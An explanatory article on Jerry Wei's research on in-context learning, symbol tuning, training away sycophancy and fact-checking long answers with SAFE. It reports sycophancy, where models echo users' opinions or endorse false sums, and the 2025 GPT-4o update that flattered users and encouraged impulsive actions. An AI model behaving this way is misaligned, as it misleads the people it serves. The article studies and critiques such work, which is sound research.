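# Jerry Wei's research on sycophancy, factuality and jailbreak defenses

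## Jerry Wei's career and his early work on how models learn from examples

Jerry Wei is an artificial intelligence researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He works on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in huge collections of documents. His main papers, nearly all of them collaborations, appeared between 2023 and 2025. They cover how a model learns a task from examples, how to train it not to echo a user's opinion, how to check long answers for truth, and how to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

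Wei entered Stanford University in September 2021 to study computer science and left in December 2022 without finishing his degree, according to his résumé. In the summer of 2022 he interned at Meta on the Android version of Messenger. That November he became a student researcher at Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI labs. In July 2023 he moved to Google DeepMind as a research engineer on Gemini post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. He has been at Anthropic since April 2024.

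Wei worked on the jailbreak defense presented in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic later announced a Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, with Wei among its nine other members. The team studied resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming (using software to attack a model and find its weak points), and monitoring for both misuse by people and misaligned behavior by the model.

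Wei's current title is Member of Technical Staff, according to his résumé and a speaker biography from the AI Accelerator Institute. One online aggregator lists him as the leader of Anthropic's Deployment Robustness team, but this is uncertain. Daniel Zhu, who works on the team, lists a May 2026 paper on jailbroken models with Wei as last author but does not name the team's leader.

Wei has published few views of his own. He and Denny Zhou wrote two Google blog posts about his papers. Caltech AI Alignment's *CAIA Speaker Event* advertised a talk by him, and getAbstract's *Defending Against AI Jailbreaks* (2025) summarizes a panel of four speakers, including Wei, without attributing views to individual speakers.

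### Training and prompting

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that determine its output. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, sets the weights by training the model to predict text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning. Developers phrase many tasks as instructions and train the model on good responses, so that it does what people ask instead of continuing their text.

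For in-context learning, the user writes a prompt with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and the model completes the pattern. This doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it "learns" doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

Fine-tuning can use synthetic data, which means examples that a program or a model makes instead of a person. Wei's later work on sycophancy and jailbreak classifiers depends on this kind of data.

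### Flipped and meaningless labels

A model can succeed at in-context learning for two reasons, and an ordinary test can't distinguish between them. Suppose a prompt contains one review that calls a film warm and funny, labeled "positive," and another that calls a film two hours of tedium, labeled "negative." The model must then label a third review, whose writer loved every minute. It may learn from the examples that praise goes with one label and complaint with the other. Or it may hardly use the examples, because it learned what "positive" means during pretraining. Researchers call this existing knowledge a semantic prior.

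Earlier evidence was mixed. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that putting random labels on the examples in a prompt barely hurt accuracy, which suggested that models rely on prior knowledge. Other groups trained small networks from scratch on regression problems and found that these networks did learn from the examples in their input.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, pulled the two explanations apart by tampering with the labels. (Jason Wei is a different person, the first author of the 2022 papers that introduced instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning. Publication lists often show both men as "J. Wei.")

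In their flipped-label test, the warm and funny film is labeled "negative" and the tedious one "positive." A model that follows the examples should call the third review "negative," while one that relies on the meaning of the words should still call it "positive." The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the prompt. A model that normally gets 80% right would get 20% if it flipped every answer.

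In the unrelated-label test, "foo" replaces "negative" and "bar" replaces "positive" as labels for film reviews. Because neither word has anything to do with films, a model's prior knowledge of labels doesn't help, and it can do better than chance only by learning from the examples that praise goes with "bar."

The researchers used seven classification tasks, including ones on film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions. They left one task, which had six labels, out of the flipping test. Each prompt usually had 16 examples per label, and each task had 100 test items. They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

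Small models hardly reacted to the flipped labels, but large ones followed them. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, and PaLM's fell as low as 31%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, as if the examples had canceled its prior knowledge without teaching it the flipped labels.

The GPT-3 result makes the effect of size less clear than the paper's title suggests. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle version of PaLM, yet the researchers counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one. They also had to assume how the InstructGPT and Codex models ranked by size, because OpenAI had not published their parameter counts. PaLM gives the best evidence because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) share their training data and method and differ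 only in size.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, accuracy dropped much more for small models than for large ones, and large models gained more from extra examples. The effect of size depended on the task. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored around chance and only the largest did well, but even small models beat chance on film reviews. The researchers also had models classify points with 16 coordinates by an undisclosed rule, a task that involved no language. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by at most 9.

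The team measured the effect of instruction tuning by comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. The tuned models did better on unrelated labels, where the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They did worse on flipped labels, and no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance even when every label was reversed. Tuning had apparently improved the models' ability to learn from examples but also strengthened their reliance on prior knowledge, which prevailed when the two conflicted.

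### Symbol tuning

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) offered a plausible reason why training on instructions would make a model keep relying on the meaning of labels. An instruction-tuning prompt defines its task both in the instruction and in label names such as "positive." The model can get the answer right without looking at the examples, so it doesn't have to learn from them.

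To fix this, they fine-tuned models on prompts that lack both aids. They took 22 public datasets, removed the instructions, and replaced each label with an arbitrary symbol from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words. Each prompt contained between 2 and 10 examples per label. A model can solve such a prompt only by working out the pattern. The extra training took little compute by the standards of the time. For the smallest model, 1,000 steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips, and for the largest they took six hours on 512 chips.

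The team then tested Flan-PaLM models on eleven datasets that neither round of fine-tuning had included, and used new symbols. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size (parameters) | Real labels and instructions | Real labels only | Symbols and instructions | Symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
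| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Tuning produces large gains when the labels are meaningless but only small ones otherwise. With symbols as labels, the tuned 62-billion-parameter model slightly outscores the untuned 540-billion-parameter one. Despite its gains elsewhere, the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points on prompts with real labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge.

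Some of the benefit carried over to problems unlike those in the tuning data, which contained only classification of ordinary text. On puzzles that involve finding the rule connecting two lists of numbers, such as dropping the last element, accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

For the flipped-label test, the researchers this time flipped the labels of the test items too, so a high score meant that the model had followed the prompt, the reverse of the earlier paper. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the smallest model, 33.7 for the middle one and 34.0 for the largest. But the instruction-tuned models had started far below chance, and the researchers reported that the average after symbol tuning was not significantly better than guessing. The tuned models did clearly follow the flipped labels on some datasets, such as one on telling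 subjective from objective sentences. Overall, symbol tuning roughly reversed the decline caused by instruction tuning, but even the original PaLM models had not been very good at following flipped labels.

### Later tests

Both papers describe models several generations old. Their main observation about size has held up on other models, though its meaning is in dispute.

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. (This Wei is Junyi Wei, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison.) They found the same pattern but offered a less favorable explanation, that larger models are easier to distract.

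Their argument starts from a toy network that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The inputs vary along *d* directions, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along each. The rank *r* of the network's attention matrix, meaning the number of directions it can use, stands in for model size. With *N* examples per prompt in training, the best network of rank *r* gives direction *i* the weight

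N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + … + λ_d)

for the first *r* directions and zero for the rest. A small network therefore ignores the minor directions, along with any noise in them. A large network uses everything, and errors in the prompt have more ways to reach its answer. The team got a similar result for a more complex toy network. In actual Llama models, when they inserted an irrelevant sentence into an example, the 13-billion model attended mainly to the relevant text and the 70-billion model attended to both.

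Distraction alone does not seem enough to explain the 2023 scores. If flipped labels only confused a model, it should score near 50%. Text-davinci-002 scored 22.5%, so it must have learned the reversed rule and applied it. Distraction fits GPT-3 better, since its accuracy fell only to chance.

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen and colleagues found that models learn from the labels in a prompt but usually do significantly worse when those labels are flipped, even with the longest prompts tested. So a model's prior still influences its predictions after it has begun to learn from the examples.

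Small models tend strongly to keep a label's usual meaning even when the examples contradict it. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. On one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% with eight correctly labeled examples and 47.4%, about chance, with eight flipped ones. The experiment does not quite establish Krishna Kumar's conclusion that prompting cannot make models of this size reverse a label's meaning, because it used at most eight examples, against 32 in the 2023 tests with two labels, and accuracy was still falling as the number rose. The paper's headline figure, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is not evidence for the conclusion either, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

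*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did badly, while fine-tuning the model's weights did much better, especially when the training prompts contained examples. This agrees with the idea behind symbol tuning. Other researchers have also used symbol tuning directly. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) applied it to Llama-2 models that had had no instruction tuning, and *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) used labels such as "alpha" and "beta" to prepare models for unfamiliar speech tasks.

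These results suggest that a model tends to follow the prompt over what it already knows when the model is large, the examples are many and consistent, and the labels carry little meaning of their own. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken this tendency. The experiments count following a false label as a skill, which assumes rather than shows that the prompt should take precedence. If the false statement in the prompt is a user's mistaken opinion, the same compliance is a fault, and Wei's next paper, on sycophancy, describes an attempt to train it away.

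## Training a model not to echo the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct. Even when a sycophantic answer is true, the fault is that the model would have given a different answer to a user with a different opinion. Researchers can therefore measure sycophancy by asking the same question, changing what the user says about it, and checking whether the answer changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a somewhat wider definition that also covers views the user only implies and answers that go against sound judgment.

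Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of agreement in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. In the first, the model repeats the user's opinion on a political question with no correct answer. This isn't a factual error, but it tells the user nothing new. In the second, the user endorses a false claim and the model agrees, even though it can recognize the claim as false, which leaves the user misinformed.

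### Opinions and false sums

To test whether models echo a user's opinion, the researchers used three sets of questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues had published in 2022. The sets came from a survey about natural language processing (the study of software that handles language), a philosophy survey, and a political quiz. In each prompt, the user gives a short biography that reveals a view, and the model picks from a list of answers. The score is the share of 1,000 answers per set that match the user's view. Without the biographies, the models showed no strong preference for the answers that would have matched.

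Larger models echoed the user's opinion more often. PaLM's rate of matching it rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised the rate at every size, including by 26.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wei and colleagues speculated that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's biography, and that instruction-tuning data may not teach a model to tell an opinion from an instruction. The effect of instruction tuning contrasts with the flipped-label tests, where instruction-tuned models held on to their prior knowledge. Tuning may make a model respond less to examples in a prompt and more to what the user asserts.

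The researchers wrote 2,500 false addition statements, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 50. They multiplied each true sum by a random factor between 100,000 and 1 million, producing claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. They asked the Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed, first with no opinion in the prompt and then with an introduction from a professor of mathematics who endorsed the claim. Without the professor, every model except the smallest rejected close to 100% of the statements, and the smallest did better than chance. With the professor, all of them tended to change their answer and agree.

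The professor's title complicates this result a little, because the prompt includes a claim of expertise as well as an opinion. Deferring to a mathematician is often sensible, but not on a sum as simple as 1 + 1. The paper reports that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in early trials, so its measurements apply to Google's research models, not to the chatbots people were using in 2023.

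### Building the training data

The remedy is a short round of extra fine-tuning on synthetic prompts in which the user's opinion has no connection to the right answer.

A program first makes claims from 17 public datasets of texts already labeled for properties such as sentiment or topic. One text might be "this movie is great," with the label "positive sentiment." The program joins each text to its label with "is" to make a true claim or "is not" to make a false one.

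It then adds a user with a random name, age and university, who is always a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, and picks at random whether this user agrees with the claim. In the paper's example, Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford, disagrees that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. The claim is true, so the training data gives "Agree" as the right answer, against the professor's view. The same text can produce four prompts:

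| Claim about "this movie is great" | User's opinion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| It is positive sentiment (true) | Agrees | Agree |
| It is positive sentiment (true) | Disagrees | Agree |
| It is not positive sentiment (false) | Agrees | Disagree |
| It is not positive sentiment (false) | Disagrees | Disagree |

A model has to judge the claim itself to get all four right, because echoing the user or always disagreeing with them gets only two right.

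This works only if the model can tell whether the claim is true. If it can't, as with "foo + bar = baz," the right answer seems to match the user's opinion at random, and the model may learn to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. To prevent this, the researchers removed the user's opinion from 100,000 of the prompts and asked each model to judge the claim alone. They then deleted every prompt whose claim the model got wrong, so each model had its own training set. The 62-billion-parameter model scored close to 100% on the addition test with this filter but behaved erratically without it.

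The filter can't remove lucky guesses. A model that knows 60% of the claims and guesses on the rest will answer about 80% correctly, so a quarter of the prompts the filter keeps will be guesses. If a model knows none of the claims, the filter will keep half the prompts, all of them guesses. The 8-billion-parameter model was close to this second case, since it scored near chance on the bare claims.

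To preserve the models' earlier skills, the researchers mixed five parts of the synthetic data with one part of ordinary instruction-tuning data. They trained the models for 1,000 steps, which took about as much computing as symbol tuning. Beyond 1,000 steps, the models' tendency to echo users' opinions slowly began to rise again.

### Results and a gap in the test

After the training, the models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often, depending on the model. On the addition test, the larger models now rejected nearly all the false statements even when the professor endorsed them. Average scores on two general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter model came to agree with every false statement on the addition test, with or without the filter, so the filter was not the cause. Wei and colleagues suspected that the model was too small to know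 which claims were true.

Every statement in the addition test was false, so a model that always disagreed would score 100%. This seriously weakens the addition scores, which look like the stronger result, because they can't distinguish a model that has learned to ignore the user's opinion from one that has learned to reject every statement. This is a practical concern because the 8-billion-parameter model did give the same answer to every item after training, although that answer was the wrong one.

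The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested true sums. In early trials the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize true sums even when the user gave no opinion. The researchers plausibly suggest that confirming that 49 + 48 is 97 requires arithmetic, whereas a model can reject 2 million just because it is far too large. But the models' trouble with true sums also weakens the claim that they "knew" the false sums were false before they saw the professor's opinion, because a general tendency to answer "disagree" would have produced some of those correct rejections.

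The opinion tests are better evidence that the remedy worked as intended. A model that had simply begun to contradict its users would almost never match their views, but the rate of matching fell by at most 10.0%. The balanced training data also gave the models no reason to prefer disagreement. The effect was modest, however, and in the 8-billion model the 8.8% reduction reversed less than half of the 26.0% increase from instruction tuning. The researchers conceded that they had used only one style of prompt, and opinion-matching fell most on the language-processing survey, whose wording the training prompts resembled. The paper does not establish whether the trained models would still agree with a user who was right.

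### Later tests of the remedy

Researchers still compare other methods with this one, for example in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026). Their results suggest that it can sharply reduce sycophancy on questions like those in the training data, but that some versions can also make a model too stubborn.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) report the most favorable result in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. They adapted the 2023 method to a 3-billion-parameter model and trained it on 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's opinion. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 24% to 1%. Accuracy rose by 22 points with the opinion present and by 1 point without it. True and false answers were balanced, so a model that gave the same answer to every question would have scored about 50%. This fills part of the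 gap in the addition test. However, the experiment was a single run on questions of the same kind as the training set, and its scores don't distinguish between correct and incorrect user opinions.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested users who were right by having a hesitant user suggest the correct answer to 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly. Three models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data, accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Without the fine-tuning, the same models accepted 60.9% to 75.2% when asked to reason step by step. The training also transferred poorly. A Llama 2 model trained to resist errors in a user's question scored 8.2% when the user challenged a correct answer, compared with 12.4% for the model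 without this training in the main experiment.

These figures may not apply fully to the 2023 recipe, because Beigi and colleagues say they designed their training data to promote disagreement with incorrect prompts, whereas the original data rewarded agreement and disagreement equally. Other experiments suggest this balance matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired every wrong opinion with a right one to stop its models from always disagreeing.

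In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) more directly measured the downside of training models to resist pressure. They counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user merely doubted it, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. A good method should lower the first rate without lowering the second. They trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, and one variant used fine-tuning in the style of the 2023 paper. The training made models better at resisting pressure in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 13 the models also became worse at using evidence.

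That count includes any decline, however small, so it makes the problem look more uniform than it was. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of common misconceptions, giving in to pressure fell by 34.4 points and correct use of evidence by less than 2, which is a good trade-off. For Llama-3.2-3B on a fact-checking dataset, giving in fell by 17.6 points and correct use of evidence by as much as 30.4. These training examples taught the models only to keep correct answers. When Ma and colleagues added examples of changing an answer in response to evidence, the number of combinations with a trade-off fell to 6 of 16. They also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which would help explain why suppressing one often affects the other.

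Telling a model not to be sycophantic has a milder version of the same drawback. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on models including DeepSeek and Doubao. The instruction reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points, but it made DeepSeek and Doubao switch from correct answers to uncertainty more often, by up to 9.4 points.

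### Newer models and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy on the 2022 opinion questions persists. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through their training. The models matched the user's view about 72% of the time after pretraining, 80% to 92% after instruction tuning, and 92% to 94% in their final versions. These results support the 2023 finding that instruction tuning increases opinion-matching, and extend it to models from other developers.

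The pattern was different for factual questions. When a user argued against a correct answer, the final models abandoned it in 43% to 68% of cases, which is still high but lower than the 59% to 78% measured after pretraining. Instruction tuning can make a model echo opinions more but abandon correct answers less, so a single sycophancy score would hide the difference. The models tested were small, and these rates may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

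Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training, a later stage that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical argument that this stage increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The two results are compatible, because the argument depends on that condition and the measurements suggest that it often doesn't hold, at least in the three models tested.

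It apparently did hold for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI started releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

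The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but the assessment did not isolate the effect of any one change. Some expert testers had reported before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was "concerning" for the company to have deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

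The 2023 tests might not have caught this problem. They measure whether a model picks the same option as the user, while much of the trouble with GPT-4o was its tone and encouragement. Studies cited in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that models represent agreement and flattery separately, so training that reduces one may leave the other largely intact.

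## Measuring whether long answers are true, and the dispute over "superhuman" rating

The sycophancy tests used claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false. A long answer about a virus or a battle has no reference answer to check it against, and it usually mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole answer right or wrong would mean little. In their 2024 paper *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to score such answers. They created LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that ask for long factual answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses a language model to split each answer into individual facts and check them by web search. Their score, F1@K, combines the share of an answer's facts that are supported with the number of supported facts relative to a desired number, K.

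### Supported facts and true facts

A long answer is factual to the extent that its individual statements are correct. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines factuality as correctness measured against established outside sources, and hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the prompt. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris Games, this answer is a factual error but not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data.

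In practice a checker can only compare statements with a source, such as Wikipedia or Google results. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a statement as supported if at least one passage in the source clearly backs it. If the source is wrong, a false statement can count as supported. The checker can also fail to find support for a true statement because the source omits it or the search misses it.

Missing evidence is much more common than contrary evidence. For *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and left 42% unresolved. SAFE has only two verdicts, so it groups unresolved claims with false ones.

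### How LongFact and SAFE work

LongFact contains 2,280 prompts written by GPT-4, according to DailyAI. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that they ask about either specific things, such as people or places, or broad concepts. Testers can also add a request for as many details and examples as possible, as Huang and Chen (2024) did in *FACTALIGN*, following the original work.

The original SAFE ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Search, DailyAI reported. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe its procedure:

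1. The model splits the answer into short statements, each with one piece of information.
2. It rewrites each statement to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. It drops statements that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining statement it writes a search query and collects the results, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the statement.

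Suppose someone asks about the Eiffel Tower and a model replies, "The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Paris. It opened in 1889 and was the world's tallest structure until 1950. The Louvre is also in Paris." SAFE might process this invented answer as follows:

| Fact after rewriting | Search results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is made of iron. | Confirm it | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Confirm it | Supported |
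| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Confirm it | Supported |
| The Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until 1950. | Give 1930 | Not supported |
| The Louvre is in Paris. | No search | Dropped as irrelevant |

Three of the four facts that count are supported, so the answer's precision is 75%. Real answers are much longer. Zhao and colleagues found that checking one with SAFE took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 without running steps in parallel.

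### The F1@K score

Precision alone is easy to exploit, because a model can score 100% by making one safe statement. F1@K therefore adds a measure of quantity. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, state it in terms of *S*, the number of supported facts, and *T*, the number of all facts checked:

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

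P is precision and R is recall, which here means progress toward K supported facts. If no fact has support, the score is zero.

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.8. At K = 50 its recall is also 0.8, so it scores 0.80. At K = 100 its recall drops to 0.4 and its score to about 0.53. Huang and Chen print a different recall formula that counts unsupported facts as well, which would give this answer 0.89 at K = 50 and 0.62 at K = 100. Song and colleagues and *FactCorrector* agree with Amatya and colleagues that only supported facts count toward recall.

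The choice of K determines how much the score rewards length. While an answer has fewer than K supported facts, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so adding a fact raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. In the example, that threshold is 40% at K = 50 and only 27% at K = 100, so a high K can reward a model for adding statements that will probably fail the check. Once the answer has K supported facts, recall can't rise further, and another fact helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average fact already there.

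Longer answers tend to be less precise. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Researchers have chosen very different values of K, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. Huang and Chen used 100, Amatya and colleagues used 19 and 20, and Song and colleagues used the median number of facts in the answers being compared.

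F1@K also gives every fact the same weight, and it has no list of what a good answer should contain, unlike the rubric grading in Wei's later work on jailbreaks. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but gets their population slightly wrong, and another names the Han, who are the majority. Each contains one false statement, but the second fails to answer the question. The paper's alternative gives more weight to facts that appear in several strong models' answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also accounts for the importance of facts when measuring recall.

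### The "superhuman" claim

The researchers compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72% of them, VentureBeat reported. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, and it was about 20 times cheaper than the human annotators. The researchers wrote that language model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance." They then used SAFE to test 13 models from four families on LongFact and found that larger models generally made fewer factual errors.

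Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of AI hype, called the word "superhuman" misleading. He wrote that it seemed to mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a real fact-checker, and compared the label to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. In the same post, which ForkLog reproduced, Marcus said he couldn't tell much about the human raters from a quick read. VentureBeat agreed that the claim needed testing against experts, and quoted no reply from the researchers.

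Marcus was right about the word "superhuman", and the human standard seems low, judging by the reported figures. If the annotators were right every time they agreed with SAFE, they were right on at most about 79% of the facts, and SAFE was right on about 93%. Any mistakes that both made would lower both figures.

The comparison may also have been unequal. Song and colleagues note that the researchers evaluated SAFE only on biographies from FActScore, an earlier fact-checking benchmark. According to Zhao and colleagues, FActScore's annotators had to rely on preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search the web. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore reflect better access to evidence rather than better judgment. Because it used only biographies, the human comparison also did not cover LongFact's wide range of topics.

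The objection that SAFE's result was due to chance is weaker. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is roughly eight points either way, so SAFE probably won between 68% and 84% of all the disagreements, which is well above half even at the low end.

### Accuracy in later tests

Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5% of them, compared with 72% in the original comparison. This fits the suspicion that the earlier annotators' limited sources caused some of the disagreements.

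SAFE did less well at catching false claims. Ning and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini on five sets of claims that people had labeled. On one set, which required world knowledge, it identified only 44% of the false claims. With the larger GPT-4o it identified 60%, so some of the weakness came from the underlying model rather than the method.

SAFE's least favorable result comes from *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Again using GPT-4o-mini, SAFE had an average balanced accuracy of 53.5%, and 53.0% on answers to LongFact prompts. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported statements equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. When most statements are true, ordinary accuracy can hide a failure to detect unsupported ones. One simplified version of Wang and colleagues' own checker was 79% accurate but caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. However, their test may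 be somewhat unfair to SAFE because it scored whole sentences. The researchers had to match SAFE's small facts back to sentences, and a single wrong "unsupported" verdict could make the result for a whole sentence wrong.

SAFE also performed poorly on research reports written by AI agents. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that it was 55.9% accurate with GPT-4.1, below the roughly 60% it would have scored by calling every claim supported. It correctly labeled only 41% of the supported claims, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document and doesn't appear in a search snippet. Their own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, scored 83.4% and cost $1.16 per claim. That lead may be somewhat inflated, since versions of the same checker had proposed corrections to the benchmark's labels.

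Huang and colleagues also tested experts, which bears on Marcus's objection. They asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check the claims in reports from their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly strong AI checkers, they reached 90.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with SAFE's, because most of the hidden claims contained errors that the researchers had inserted. They still suggest that an expert working alone with limited time is a less reliable standard than Marcus assumes, at least for technical research.

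### Splitting and searching

Some of SAFE's problems come from its first step, extracting facts from an answer. Song and colleagues showed human raters lists of facts extracted from the same texts by SAFE and by their own method, VERISCORE. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. SAFE had extracted opinions and trivial statements such as "3.2 is a number," and it had turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping facts. Because F1@K counts facts, such overlaps can raise or lower a score even when the answer stays the same.

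The test partly explains the size of VERISCORE's win. Song and colleagues asked the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which they had designed VERISCORE to avoid, and they left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. Splitting an answer into claims need not distort what it says. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors examined 410 claims from another model-based splitter. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 needed more context to make sense. The main danger seems to be splitting too finely. Wang and colleagues counted about 94 claims per answer for SAFE and 34 for VERISCORE.

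The source of evidence matters too. Huang and Chen replaced Google with Wikipedia search and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported facts and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. Two checkers can find similar numbers of errors in an answer while disagreeing about which statements are wrong, so these correlations alone don't show that Wikipedia is a good cheap substitute. Long answers also tend to have more supported facts whatever the source, which helps raise the first correlation.

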